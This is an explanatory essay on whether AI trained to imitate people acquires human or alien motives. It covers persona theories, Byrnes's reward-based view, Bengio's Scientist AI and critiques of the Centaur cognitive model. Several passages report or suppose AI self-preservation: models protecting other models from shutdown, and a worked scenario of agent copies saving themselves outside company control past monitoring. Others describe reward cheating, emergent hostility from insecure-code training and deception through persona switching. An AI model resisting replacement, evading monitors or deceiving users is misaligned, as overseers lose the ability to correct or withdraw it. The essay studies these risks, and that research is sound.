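People sometimes predict each other by becoming a little like each other. Somebody who wants to know what Alice will do when she is angry can let part of themselves be angry and see how they would act. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because both people have the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for the other's. A language model starts without that template and has to learn to predict a huge variety of minds from scratch. They don't expect the best way of doing that to involve becoming angry first. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually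 keeps track of several possibilities instead of simulating one in detail.

### How far the analogy holds

Drunkenness is an unusually favourable example for this argument because it makes people worse at thinking. Ambition and honesty don't, so training would be less likely to remove them. But a network that was honest in every context would predict liars badly, so training shouldn't give the whole network any one person's temperament. The network could still run something like Alice's anger while predicting Alice, then switch to something like Carol's calm when predicting Carol.

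Critics of the 2023 argument think that networks may often work this way. They point out that brains also minimise prediction error, since part of their work is to predict sensory input. That task can also be arbitrarily hard, because predicting the readings of a particle detector requires an understanding of particle physics. People still think like people, so the difficulty of doing a task perfectly reveals little about how a system with limited resources will approach it. One critic imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the time by chance without learning anything about codes.

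These critics focus on the simplest way to predict well. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so she works out 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14. There are 4,095 ways to subtract one two-digit number from another without going below zero. A network could memorise her answer to every one, or it could learn her rule, which fits in a sentence. The rule is far simpler, and it is also how she gets her answers. Random slips follow no rule, so a network can only give them a probability.

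Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who think imitating human text can't produce superhuman ability. He agreed that the tasks brains evolved for are in principle no easier to solve perfectly, and said he had never claimed otherwise. This point doesn't affect his first conclusion, but it weakens the second, because a hard task doesn't by itself produce an alien mind.

The pupil example also supports part of the actress analogy. A network that has learned the pupil's faulty rule can still subtract correctly when it predicts someone else's answers, so it represents her mistake without being prone to it. It might represent people's motives in the same way. If so, the practical question is which of those motives, if any, control what the model does.

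The point about shared brains applies mostly to a network at the start of training. After learning to predict thousands of angry people, the network may have built its own template from what they have in common, which it can reuse to predict the next angry person.

One test would be to compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the predicted reasoning gives a more accurate forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead it to correct answers for the same reasons they do in people. Models tend to solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning. This is some evidence for a human-like process, though developers now also train that reasoning with rewards.

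### A chatbot as a character

The rival view also distinguishes the network from the people it predicts. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) calls the network a simulator and the things it simulates simulacra. It compares the simulator to a law of physics, which can govern a person, somebody with the opposite values, or a rock. Under its "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill its own power allows. The network doesn't share its characters' goals, since it could just as well continue the story by having somebody foil them.

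*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to chatbots, which get a good deal of training after pretraining. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, and a model that can infer that persona can predict their text more easily.

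Marks and colleagues argue that a network learns many personas during pretraining, because predicting what people write requires modelling what they believe and want. In a story that one network completed, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the network has to track what each of them knows and wants.

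Developers can turn this network into a rough assistant without further training. They write a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", stop where the Assistant should speak, and let the network predict the reply. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, then makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful. The theory's central claim is that the Assistant remains a character throughout. Post-training selects and refines a persona roughly within the range available from pretraining, and that persona's traits largely determine what the chatbot does. Since so many of these personas are human, the assistant is human-like by default. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

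Networks can acquire goals without modelling humans, as they do when they learn chess from scratch by playing themselves. But Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse personas because this is easier for a network that can already simulate agents with all kinds of goals and only has to select one. The behaviour that developers train for is also behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different animals.

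In this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially assigns a 97% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 2% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. The network is then trained on an example in which the Assistant adds a security hole to a user's code without being asked. A careful programmer would do this 0.1% of the time, a careless one 5% and a malicious one 30%, so the probability of malice rises to about 60%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would have barely changed. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and why this doesn't happen when the training prompts request the insecure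 code.

One critic objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, because careless programmers are far more common than malicious ones. The example above assumes that 2% of programmers are careless. If 20% are careless instead, with correspondingly fewer careful ones, the probability of malice still rises from 1% to 22%, so the theory does predict the direction of the change. The size of the change depends on frequencies that nobody has measured.

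Studies of networks' internal activity also fit the theory. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places the Assistant along the main dimension on which a network's characters differ. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion is as easy to detect in a network's activity before post-training as after.

However, a model with human-like parts may not be human-like as a whole. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, including values that nobody intended it to have. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes how post-training gives the model one consistent voice but makes it much less able to take on whatever personality fits the conversation. An assistant may therefore imitate people in general less well than the pretrained network it came from.

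Chatbots also make mistakes that few people would, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network's limits as an author, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a chemist who does. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one could attribute almost any inhuman behaviour to the same limits.

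### Whether the network has goals of its own

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so helps it achieve them. AI researchers often picture this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask that it could take off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so every goal the chatbot pursues is the Assistant's.

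An intermediate case is a network that has learned a simple way of choosing which persona speaks. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. But the system still deceives its users, in a way that someone who examined only the characters' motives would miss.

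The persona could also have another persona behind it, like an actor with opinions about the part. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad. This possibility is close to Cohen and Hutter's character destiny objection.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to set it. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the network was predicting the user's next word, not the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task that Claude prefers. The pretrained network it was built from typically gave each side about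 50%.

A neutral predictor of text shouldn't favor either outcome of the coin flip, so this preference is good evidence that post-training produces more than a neutral predictor. It is much weaker evidence of an alien goal, because the preference is one the Assistant character has. The network may have absorbed that preference, learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or come to give other characters some of the Assistant's traits.

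Outside chat transcripts, post-trained networks mostly behave like pretrained ones. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue format, it continued as if the request were a line in a computer file. They count this as evidence against the shoggoth, since a network with strong goals of its own might show them there too. The evidence is modest, because such a network would have little to gain by pursuing its goals in response to a stray line.

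### Desires that don't come from data

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, which brains don't do. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a". A person listening to speech also learns to predict what comes next, but they predict sounds, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth. No simple mechanism converts one into the other. People imitate when they want to, consciously or not. Somebody may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and lose interest when a person they despise takes it up.

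So watching people teaches a brain facts but doesn't give it new desires. In Byrnes's example, an observer sees Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with an ice cream. The observer now knows how to get ice cream, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this, because people can understand another mind without sharing its desires, as hunters and soldiers do when they use that understanding to kill.

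In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old regions. These innate drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks all human desires come from them directly or indirectly, including the desires for compassion and justice. Most people also have innate social drives, so they feel sorry for someone who looks miserable. An AI that learned as a brain does, but without those social drives, could understand people very well and remain indifferent to them.

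The claim that every human desire has this source is a strong one about neuroscience. His argument about AI needs only a weaker claim, that observing people doesn't create concern for them in a learner that starts with none. Wolf cubs raised in loving homes support this, since they had plenty of human company and still grew up to behave like wolves.

Byrnes treats language models as an exception because pretraining turns observations of people into behaviour. He says the behaviour brings with it the human-like desires, habits and beliefs that underlie it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, he says he doesn't accept Yudkowsky's 2023 argument. He worries about later systems that get their abilities mainly from planning and reward.

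To show how much imitation contributes to today's models, Byrnes guesses that a network's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training. On these figures, the chance doubles about 156 times during pretraining and only 8 times afterwards. This is only limited reassurance, because many of the 156 doublings go into basics such as writing coherent English, and a few doublings can greatly change a model's character. In the insecure-code example, fewer than six doublings raised the probability of malice from 1% to 60%.

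A commenter on the 2026 essay asks why a good enough imitator couldn't also copy how people learn and invent, including their social instincts. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning process that gets him from one to the other. He expects open-ended discovery to need a different source of ability, which would also bring a different source of motives.

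### What each view predicts

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Marks and colleagues | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives behind dangerous behaviour | Strange ones, hidden by human-like behaviour | Familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment | Fairly human while imitation dominates, ruthless once planning and reward do |
| Effect of training on examples of kindness | A better performance of kindness | A kinder Assistant | Kinder language models, but no new concern for people in a brain-like learner |
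| What would make an AI care about people | Something other than training it to predict kind words | A suitable persona, if the persona controls the system | Innate social drives, or imitation that remains the main source of ability |

The first row is the easiest to compare with experience. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, said in a December 2025 talk that if models had alien motives, some should by then have concluded that they didn't want what humans want and ought to take over. He had seen models cheat for reward and place some value on their own survival, but he hadn't seen any reach that conclusion. As evidence on the other side, he described one model whose private reasoning about whether to cheat kept turning into phrases about "illusions" and "marinade", which is hard to recognise as human thought. The lack of takeover reasoning is fair evidence about the models of 2025, but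 it will be weaker evidence as models improve, because a capable system with alien aims would have good reason not to write them down.

People also disagree about how much of a model's character comes from its data. One critic of the persona model bets that the same kind of network trained on an alien civilisation's writings would have more in common with our language models than our language models have with us. Both would write a whole computer program in one go without getting tired, and both would begin each session with no memory of the last. Others reply that only the network trained on human writing could predict how a person would resolve a moral dilemma, and that developers can connect that prediction to real actions. Both sides could be right, because the critic is comparing how the systems work, while the reply is about what they would choose. What they would choose matters more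 for whether an imitator has anything like human goals.

Of the three views, only Byrnes's implies that the same human records should produce very different motives in different kinds of learner. He expects language models to become less human-like as reward accounts for more of their ability. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona model is roughly true today but makes a similar forecast, because heavy further training wouldn't make a persona mature in the way a person does.

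## The view that human motives are themselves the danger

Some researchers think an agent trained on human records would be dangerous even if it acquired human goals and kept them, because good motives are only part of what makes people safe to live with. People also have limited power, think at human speed and depend on others who can refuse to help. An AI with the same motives might have none of those limits.

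### Nobody has had total power

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objected to their starting point, that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity. He thought this reflects people's abilities rather than what they would choose to do. He wrote that there is "zero data" on how a person would behave after suddenly acquiring that much power, and he expected that some people would use it to subjugate everyone else. He still thought imitators were probably safe, but only because he doubted that they would become so powerful, which he considered a poor guarantee in the long run.

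Another commenter replied that wealth and power appeal less to people as they get more of them. The commenter argued that somebody who receives $10 million has little reason to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that few people would want that much without broad consent. Matthew disagreed, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without consent, provided they could keep and spend it. Neither had evidence for their estimate.

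They were closer on extinction. People who seek power usually want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it. Matthew was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't choose extinction, though he called this an extrapolation. His objection is therefore a limited challenge to Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is only about extinction. It is a stronger challenge to the hope that a human-like agent would leave people in charge. An imitator would have to extrapolate too. It has no records of anyone with total power, so training can't correct it if it extrapolates badly.

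### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has a broader worry that he calls "human safety problems". He thinks many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, so designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. Human values developed in a narrow range of conditions and may fail outside it, just as machine-learning systems can fail on inputs unlike their training data.

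Sudden power is one such condition, because a person's moral development may not keep up with it. New technology could also offer pleasures that people can't resist, as some already struggle to resist games and social media. A capable AI could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even if it is trying to help.

In one thought experiment, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no stable intuition about whether it is acceptable to switch the game off. They are also unsure whether it helps to save the game first if the player never means to resume it, or whether it matters that an identical copy is running on another machine. Leaving the game on forever isn't obviously safe either, since it uses resources that could do good elsewhere. An AI with human values would often face such questions, because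 developers routinely save, copy and switch off AI systems.

People disagree about which part of human judgement to trust in such cases. Some trust gut feelings, because a person whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people may still recoil from doing it. Others point out that gut feelings come from narrow experience and need to be corrected by careful thought. Each can check the other, but cults and Nazism suggest that skilled persuaders can sometimes overcome both.

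On the other hand, explicit reasoning has worked fairly well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. The analogy with machine learning doesn't settle how far human values generalise to new situations, and Dai himself has asked for empirical evidence of how serious the problem is. The philosophers Dale and Saad are more pessimistic in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

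If Dai is right, a more accurate imitator isn't always safer. Wyeth wanted a model that would act as the person would in new situations, but the person might act badly in some of them.

### Ordinary motives in an imitator

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries about motives that are normal in people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI trained to imitate people can acquire both agency and the wish to survive. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that learns to continue their writing learns to act as someone with goals would. The prompt evokes a persona, which may have goals that aren't in the prompt. Some people in the AI's position would want more freedom or try to avoid being shut down, and might deceive their users to get their way. Developers can't foresee every prompt, so they can't be sure of excluding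 such personas.

Michael Cohen, who defended imitators with Hutter, also co-wrote this 2025 paper. The two papers are compatible, because the 2025 paper also covers lesser harms and systems with tools and many copies, but they differ in emphasis. The 2025 paper suggests that copying alone might take an imitator beyond human capabilities.

It isn't clear how much of an AI's self-preservation would come from imitation. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, uses this to explain the self-preservation observed in tests, and rejects the idea of a survival instinct. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, thinks that imitation may reinforce the same tendency. Removing human motives from the training data would remove only the imitated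 part. One reason to think there is an imitated part is that models have also acted to protect other models from shutdown, as Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports. This often does nothing for the user's goal, and *AI Safety* (2026) suggests imitated human drives as a possible explanation.

### One modest trait in ten thousand copies

A person who wants power has to sleep, grows old, and needs guards, clerks and cooks who might refuse. Software doesn't age, and anyone who has the file can copy it or run it on faster machines. Bengio and colleagues add that millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can talk, and that an AI with good enough robots wouldn't need human labour.

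Bengio and colleagues think this would undermine any bargain between people and AI. Human groups tend to keep agreements when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. A self-preserving AI might keep an agreement only until it no longer needed people. The researchers think such an AI would be more like an invasive species than a predator, because predators depend on their prey and so leave some alive, whereas developers design AI to do the work that people do now.

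Developers can also edit an AI, which no employer can do to an employee, so they can remove a bad trait if they find one. But an agent with human motives might see the edit much as a person would see brainwashing, and resist it.

An example with invented numbers shows how copying changes the effect of a trait. A conscientious bookkeeper is reluctant to give up her job to a successor. If her employer hired one, there is a 1% chance that she would do more than complain, perhaps by quietly making herself hard to replace. This is a minor flaw in one person, who would eventually retire or find other work.

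Now suppose that a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent that imitates her, and announces on Friday evening that a new model will take over on Monday. About 100 copies act on their reluctance. For the bookkeeper, staying on means keeping her desk, but for software it can mean saving a copy of itself on a machine that the company doesn't control. If the company's monitoring stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, the chance that it stops all of them is

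0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

On average, five attempts succeed, but one may be enough for all the copies. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" an AI tries to preserve could be a set of goals rather than a particular copy. By contrast, if 100 human bookkeepers tried to keep their jobs and one succeeded, the other 99 would still be out of work.

Speed adds to the problem. If the agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person, each copy can do 3,000 hours of thinking in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The bookkeeper has only the weekend to think, and her friends will probably use some of that time to calm her down.

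The calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. But copies of one model tend to reason similarly, so a monitor may catch all their attempts or miss them all. It is also unclear how much an unpaid agent would mind losing its job. And the survival of a copy with a bookkeeper's motives would fall far short of a takeover. The more immediate problem for the company is that it can no longer be sure of withdrawing a model that turns out to be faulty.

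### Restraint, care and the choice of donor

The same bookkeeper would do nothing drastic 99% of the time, because she is honest, likes her colleagues and doesn't want to get into trouble. A faithful imitator would copy that restraint along with the reluctance. A wish to survive doesn't by itself make an agent murderous. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that people resist death and brainwashing, and don't fully share each other's values, yet aren't currently trying to wipe each other out.

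One counterargument is that small differences in values matter much more under extreme optimisation. Two people may agree about almost every ordinary choice but disagree completely about the best possible universe, because the search for it includes options far outside the cases they agree on. Carlsmith discusses whether this applies between humans in an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, and he thinks the usual theoretical arguments would apply to people too. That is a reason either to doubt the arguments or to worry about people as well, depending on how plausible it seems.

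A comment on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* takes the doubt further, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but children are an unusually reassuring comparison. They begin with no power and spend years learning to live with other people, whereas a company could start a million capable agents in an afternoon.

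Developers could also choose whom to imitate. Another commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey, pointed out that some extremists want a large part of humanity dead, so a model that imitated them would be dangerous. The reply was that such groups probably couldn't afford the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate people in general. More selective proposals would train models on brain recordings from especially kind donors.

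Copying makes that choice matter more. Suppose 1% of people would seize total power if they could. A million agents that each imitate a different person would include about 10,000 potential tyrants, and 990,000 others who might stop them. If all million imitate one person picked at random, there is a 99% chance that none would seize power and a 1% chance that all would, with no other agents to oppose them. Careful selection should reduce that 1%. But a donor's past only shows how they behave with ordinary amounts of power, so Matthew's objection applies to donors too.

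The strongest argument for human motives may be that the alternatives are worse. Carlsmith thinks strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power. But he uses "human-like" to mean motives built from human concepts, such as honesty, and not necessarily the motives that people have. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, even an instruction to shut down. Few people would obey that instruction, so a faithful copy of a good person might be a poor model for such a system.

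Carlsmith acknowledges that this kind of obedience raises ethical questions, since an AI's own motives, rather than force, would keep it in servitude, but he sets them aside. Matthew thinks a future in which AI systems gradually displaced people might not be very bad morally, because humans aren't the only beings that matter, though he still calls it a great risk to humanity. Bengio says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have experiences, but he and his co-authors worry that people's readiness to see consciousness in machines could lead some people to give AI systems a wish to survive.

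### A predictor without motives

Bengio's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, is a system with no motives of its own. He launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The system would learn from much of the same human writing as a language model, but would treat it as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy.

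*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Scientist AI. Training an imitator on the words "please don't replace me" makes it more likely to write such a plea in a similar situation. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. It would estimate the probability of facts that might explain the record, such as that the person feared losing his job or was joking. Users could ask how likely a statement is to be true, rather than what somebody would say about it.

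The predictor wouldn't take actions itself, but it could serve as a guardrail for other AI agents. Separate code would use it to estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Developers would train the predictor only on a fixed set of data, and never reward or select a version because of what its predictions caused in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that without that feedback, nothing in training would favour a predictor that tries to bring about particular outcomes.

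Their safety argument leads to a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping possible predictors according to how well each meets the training objective, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated false assurances that an action was safe. They expect C to stay small because training never rewards the harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure R or C for a working system.

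The paper also specifies what relabelling human text must achieve, but gives no finished method. Its bound covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. Such agents could bring human motives back. The 2025 paper warns that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what somebody with a given goal would do next, and have other software carry out the answers. It proposes that another copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers for harm, backed by laws and international treaties.

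## Models trained on people's recorded choices and actions

Most of the arguments so far depend on what a network learns when it is trained to predict people. Psychology experiments are a good way to find out, because psychologists design them so that different mental processes lead to different choices.

In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose a ship lands on its less likely planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to the other ship, which usually flies to that planet.

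The best-known model trained on such experiments is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as able to predict and simulate people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well on the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but they dispute whether it captures anything about how people choose.

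### How Centaur learned

Binz and colleagues made Psych-101 by transcribing 160 experiments into plain English by hand. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning left those parameters unchanged and trained small additions called adapters alongside them. An ordinary layer of the network multiplies its input X by a grid of weights W. With an adapter, the output becomes

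Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands them back to full size, and α scales their contribution. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together have about 131,000. Across the whole network, the adapters increase the number of parameters by 0.15%.

Training minimised log loss only on the participants' responses. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. When the researchers trained the model for longer, it began to overfit, learning quirks of the training data that didn't carry over to new people. Since the adapters are so small, much of Centaur's ability probably comes from Llama, which had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

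### What it predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They then tested it on three tasks that differed more from the training data. The first was the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second was a game with three slot machines, whereas the slot-machine games in Psych-101 have either two machines or more than three. The third used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning.

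| Average log loss per response (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, it clearly beat Llama in five. In the other, which involved a long series of dependent decisions, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

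The comparison put the specialised models at some disadvantage. Each had one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur could adjust to each person as it read their earlier choices. In the game with three machines, the specialised model used parameters from a game with two and did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 1.10. Centaur's lead there is partly due to weak competition. Its lead over Llama is more informative, because both models read the same transcripts.

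Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with fMRI recordings of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain signal from the network's activity, then tested it on a held-out part of the session. Centaur's activity consistently predicted the signal better than Llama's, although Centaur wasn't trained on brain data. For five other people reading unrelated sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the gain wasn't significant in any single layer.

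This is weak evidence of a shared process, because any system that tracks the same game will have some internal activity that rises and falls with the player's wins and losses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that language models without task-specific fine-tuning could also reach high agreement with fMRI data. When given a description of how the two-step task works, such models also fit people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did.

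### Perfect recall of 256 digits

Most people can repeat back a list of about seven digits. Bowers (2025) reports that when he and his colleagues tested Centaur on lists of different lengths, it showed no human-like limit and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. In a reaction-time task, it could also respond accurately "in 1 ms" when asked to, which no person can do.

The digit result arises because a person has to hold the digits in memory, while Centaur has them in the text it is processing, and language models are good at copying text. Fine-tuning can teach such a model how often people make mistakes on lists as long as those in the experiments, without giving it a limited memory. Maia-2, the chess network that imitates weak players, similarly kept the information it needed to play much better. An imitator may therefore have human limits only on inputs similar to its training data,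 which is a problem for anyone relying on those limits for safety.

The reaction-time result is weaker evidence, since a language model has no reaction time in the human sense and the request was absurd. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it, and did so better than the specialised models. But a model that had learned why people need time would presumably predict that anyone forced to answer in a millisecond would guess.

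In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought, and that it would explain little even if it passed tests of these constraints. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story on the website Kritik Bakis, Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock but works differently inside.

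### How much comes from earlier choices

People tend to repeat their choices. Someone who has picked the safer gamble nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can predict this without a description of the tenth gamble. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) tested how much Centaur depends on such patterns by separating the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when the prompt left out earlier choices.

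An analysis in the original Centaur paper supports the same conclusion. Binz and colleagues could estimate the noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later. Centaur scored well above it, which was possible because the estimate treats each choice separately, while Centaur could use patterns across a session. When it had to predict each choice separately, Centaur only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling.

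It is legitimate for a model to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones, which may reveal a real trait, such as caution. But a model can learn that a person usually avoids risk without learning how they weigh risk against reward.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In separate conditions, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the person's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two tasks with only the key presses. But it did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the removed information.

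Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. However, the order to output J is a poor test of this, because the transcript that followed it came from a real participant who had never seen that order and often pressed other keys. After a few trials, anyone predicting this person's choices should assume that they aren't following the J rule. Removing the instructions also removes less information than it seems to, because a line such as "You press C and get −8 points" reveals much of the task. The condition with only key presses is the most damaging to Centaur, since nothing in it describes a task.

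Oh and Gobet repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with eight of their own smaller models, also trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they altered the prompt:

R = (ln k − loss with altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with original prompt)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Removing the instructions left R at 0.84. The researchers then also blanked out what the participants saw and were told, so that "−8 points" became "some points", while keeping the layout of each trial. R fell to −0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices, it was −0.26.

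On most tasks, then, these models need the content of the experiment and can't rely on earlier choices alone. Xie and Zhu's result held on the sequential tasks they had used, but not on average across the larger set. The size of the drop probably overstates how much the models depend on the content. A model that only lacked information could guess and score zero. Scores below zero mean that it made confident mistakes, perhaps because a transcript full of phrases like "some points" was unlike anything in its training data.

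Oh and Gobet's second test avoids that problem because it only shuffles the order of earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer of money depends on the previous answer. This is good evidence that the models respond to an experiment's structure, although a statistical summary of the experiment could do that just as well as a human-like process.

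### When the model has to choose for itself

So far, the model has mostly predicted one choice at a time, with the person's earlier choices in the prompt. A harder test is to have it play a whole session using its own choices. Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out more often until the machines swap payout rates halfway through. Suppose a player stays with the first machine for 55 trials, then moves to the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will get 98 of the final 99 trials right, but it will never switch machines when it plays a session using its own choices.

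They ran Centaur 32 times on a version of this game with 100 trials. It predicted recorded choices better than Llama did, but its own choices moved only weakly towards the better machine after the swap. Some runs never switched, and others wavered between the machines as if at random. Llama adapted more convincingly. The recorded choices came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people, so the test doesn't directly measure how far Centaur's play is from people's.

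The second game, called the horizon task, did use human data. Players choose freely between two machines, either once or six times. People with six choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted players' choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own play didn't show this effect. In a third task, a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101, the player has to notice when the sorting rule changes. Centaur was worse than a specialised model at predicting people's choices in this task, and when it played, it made many more errors than people do.

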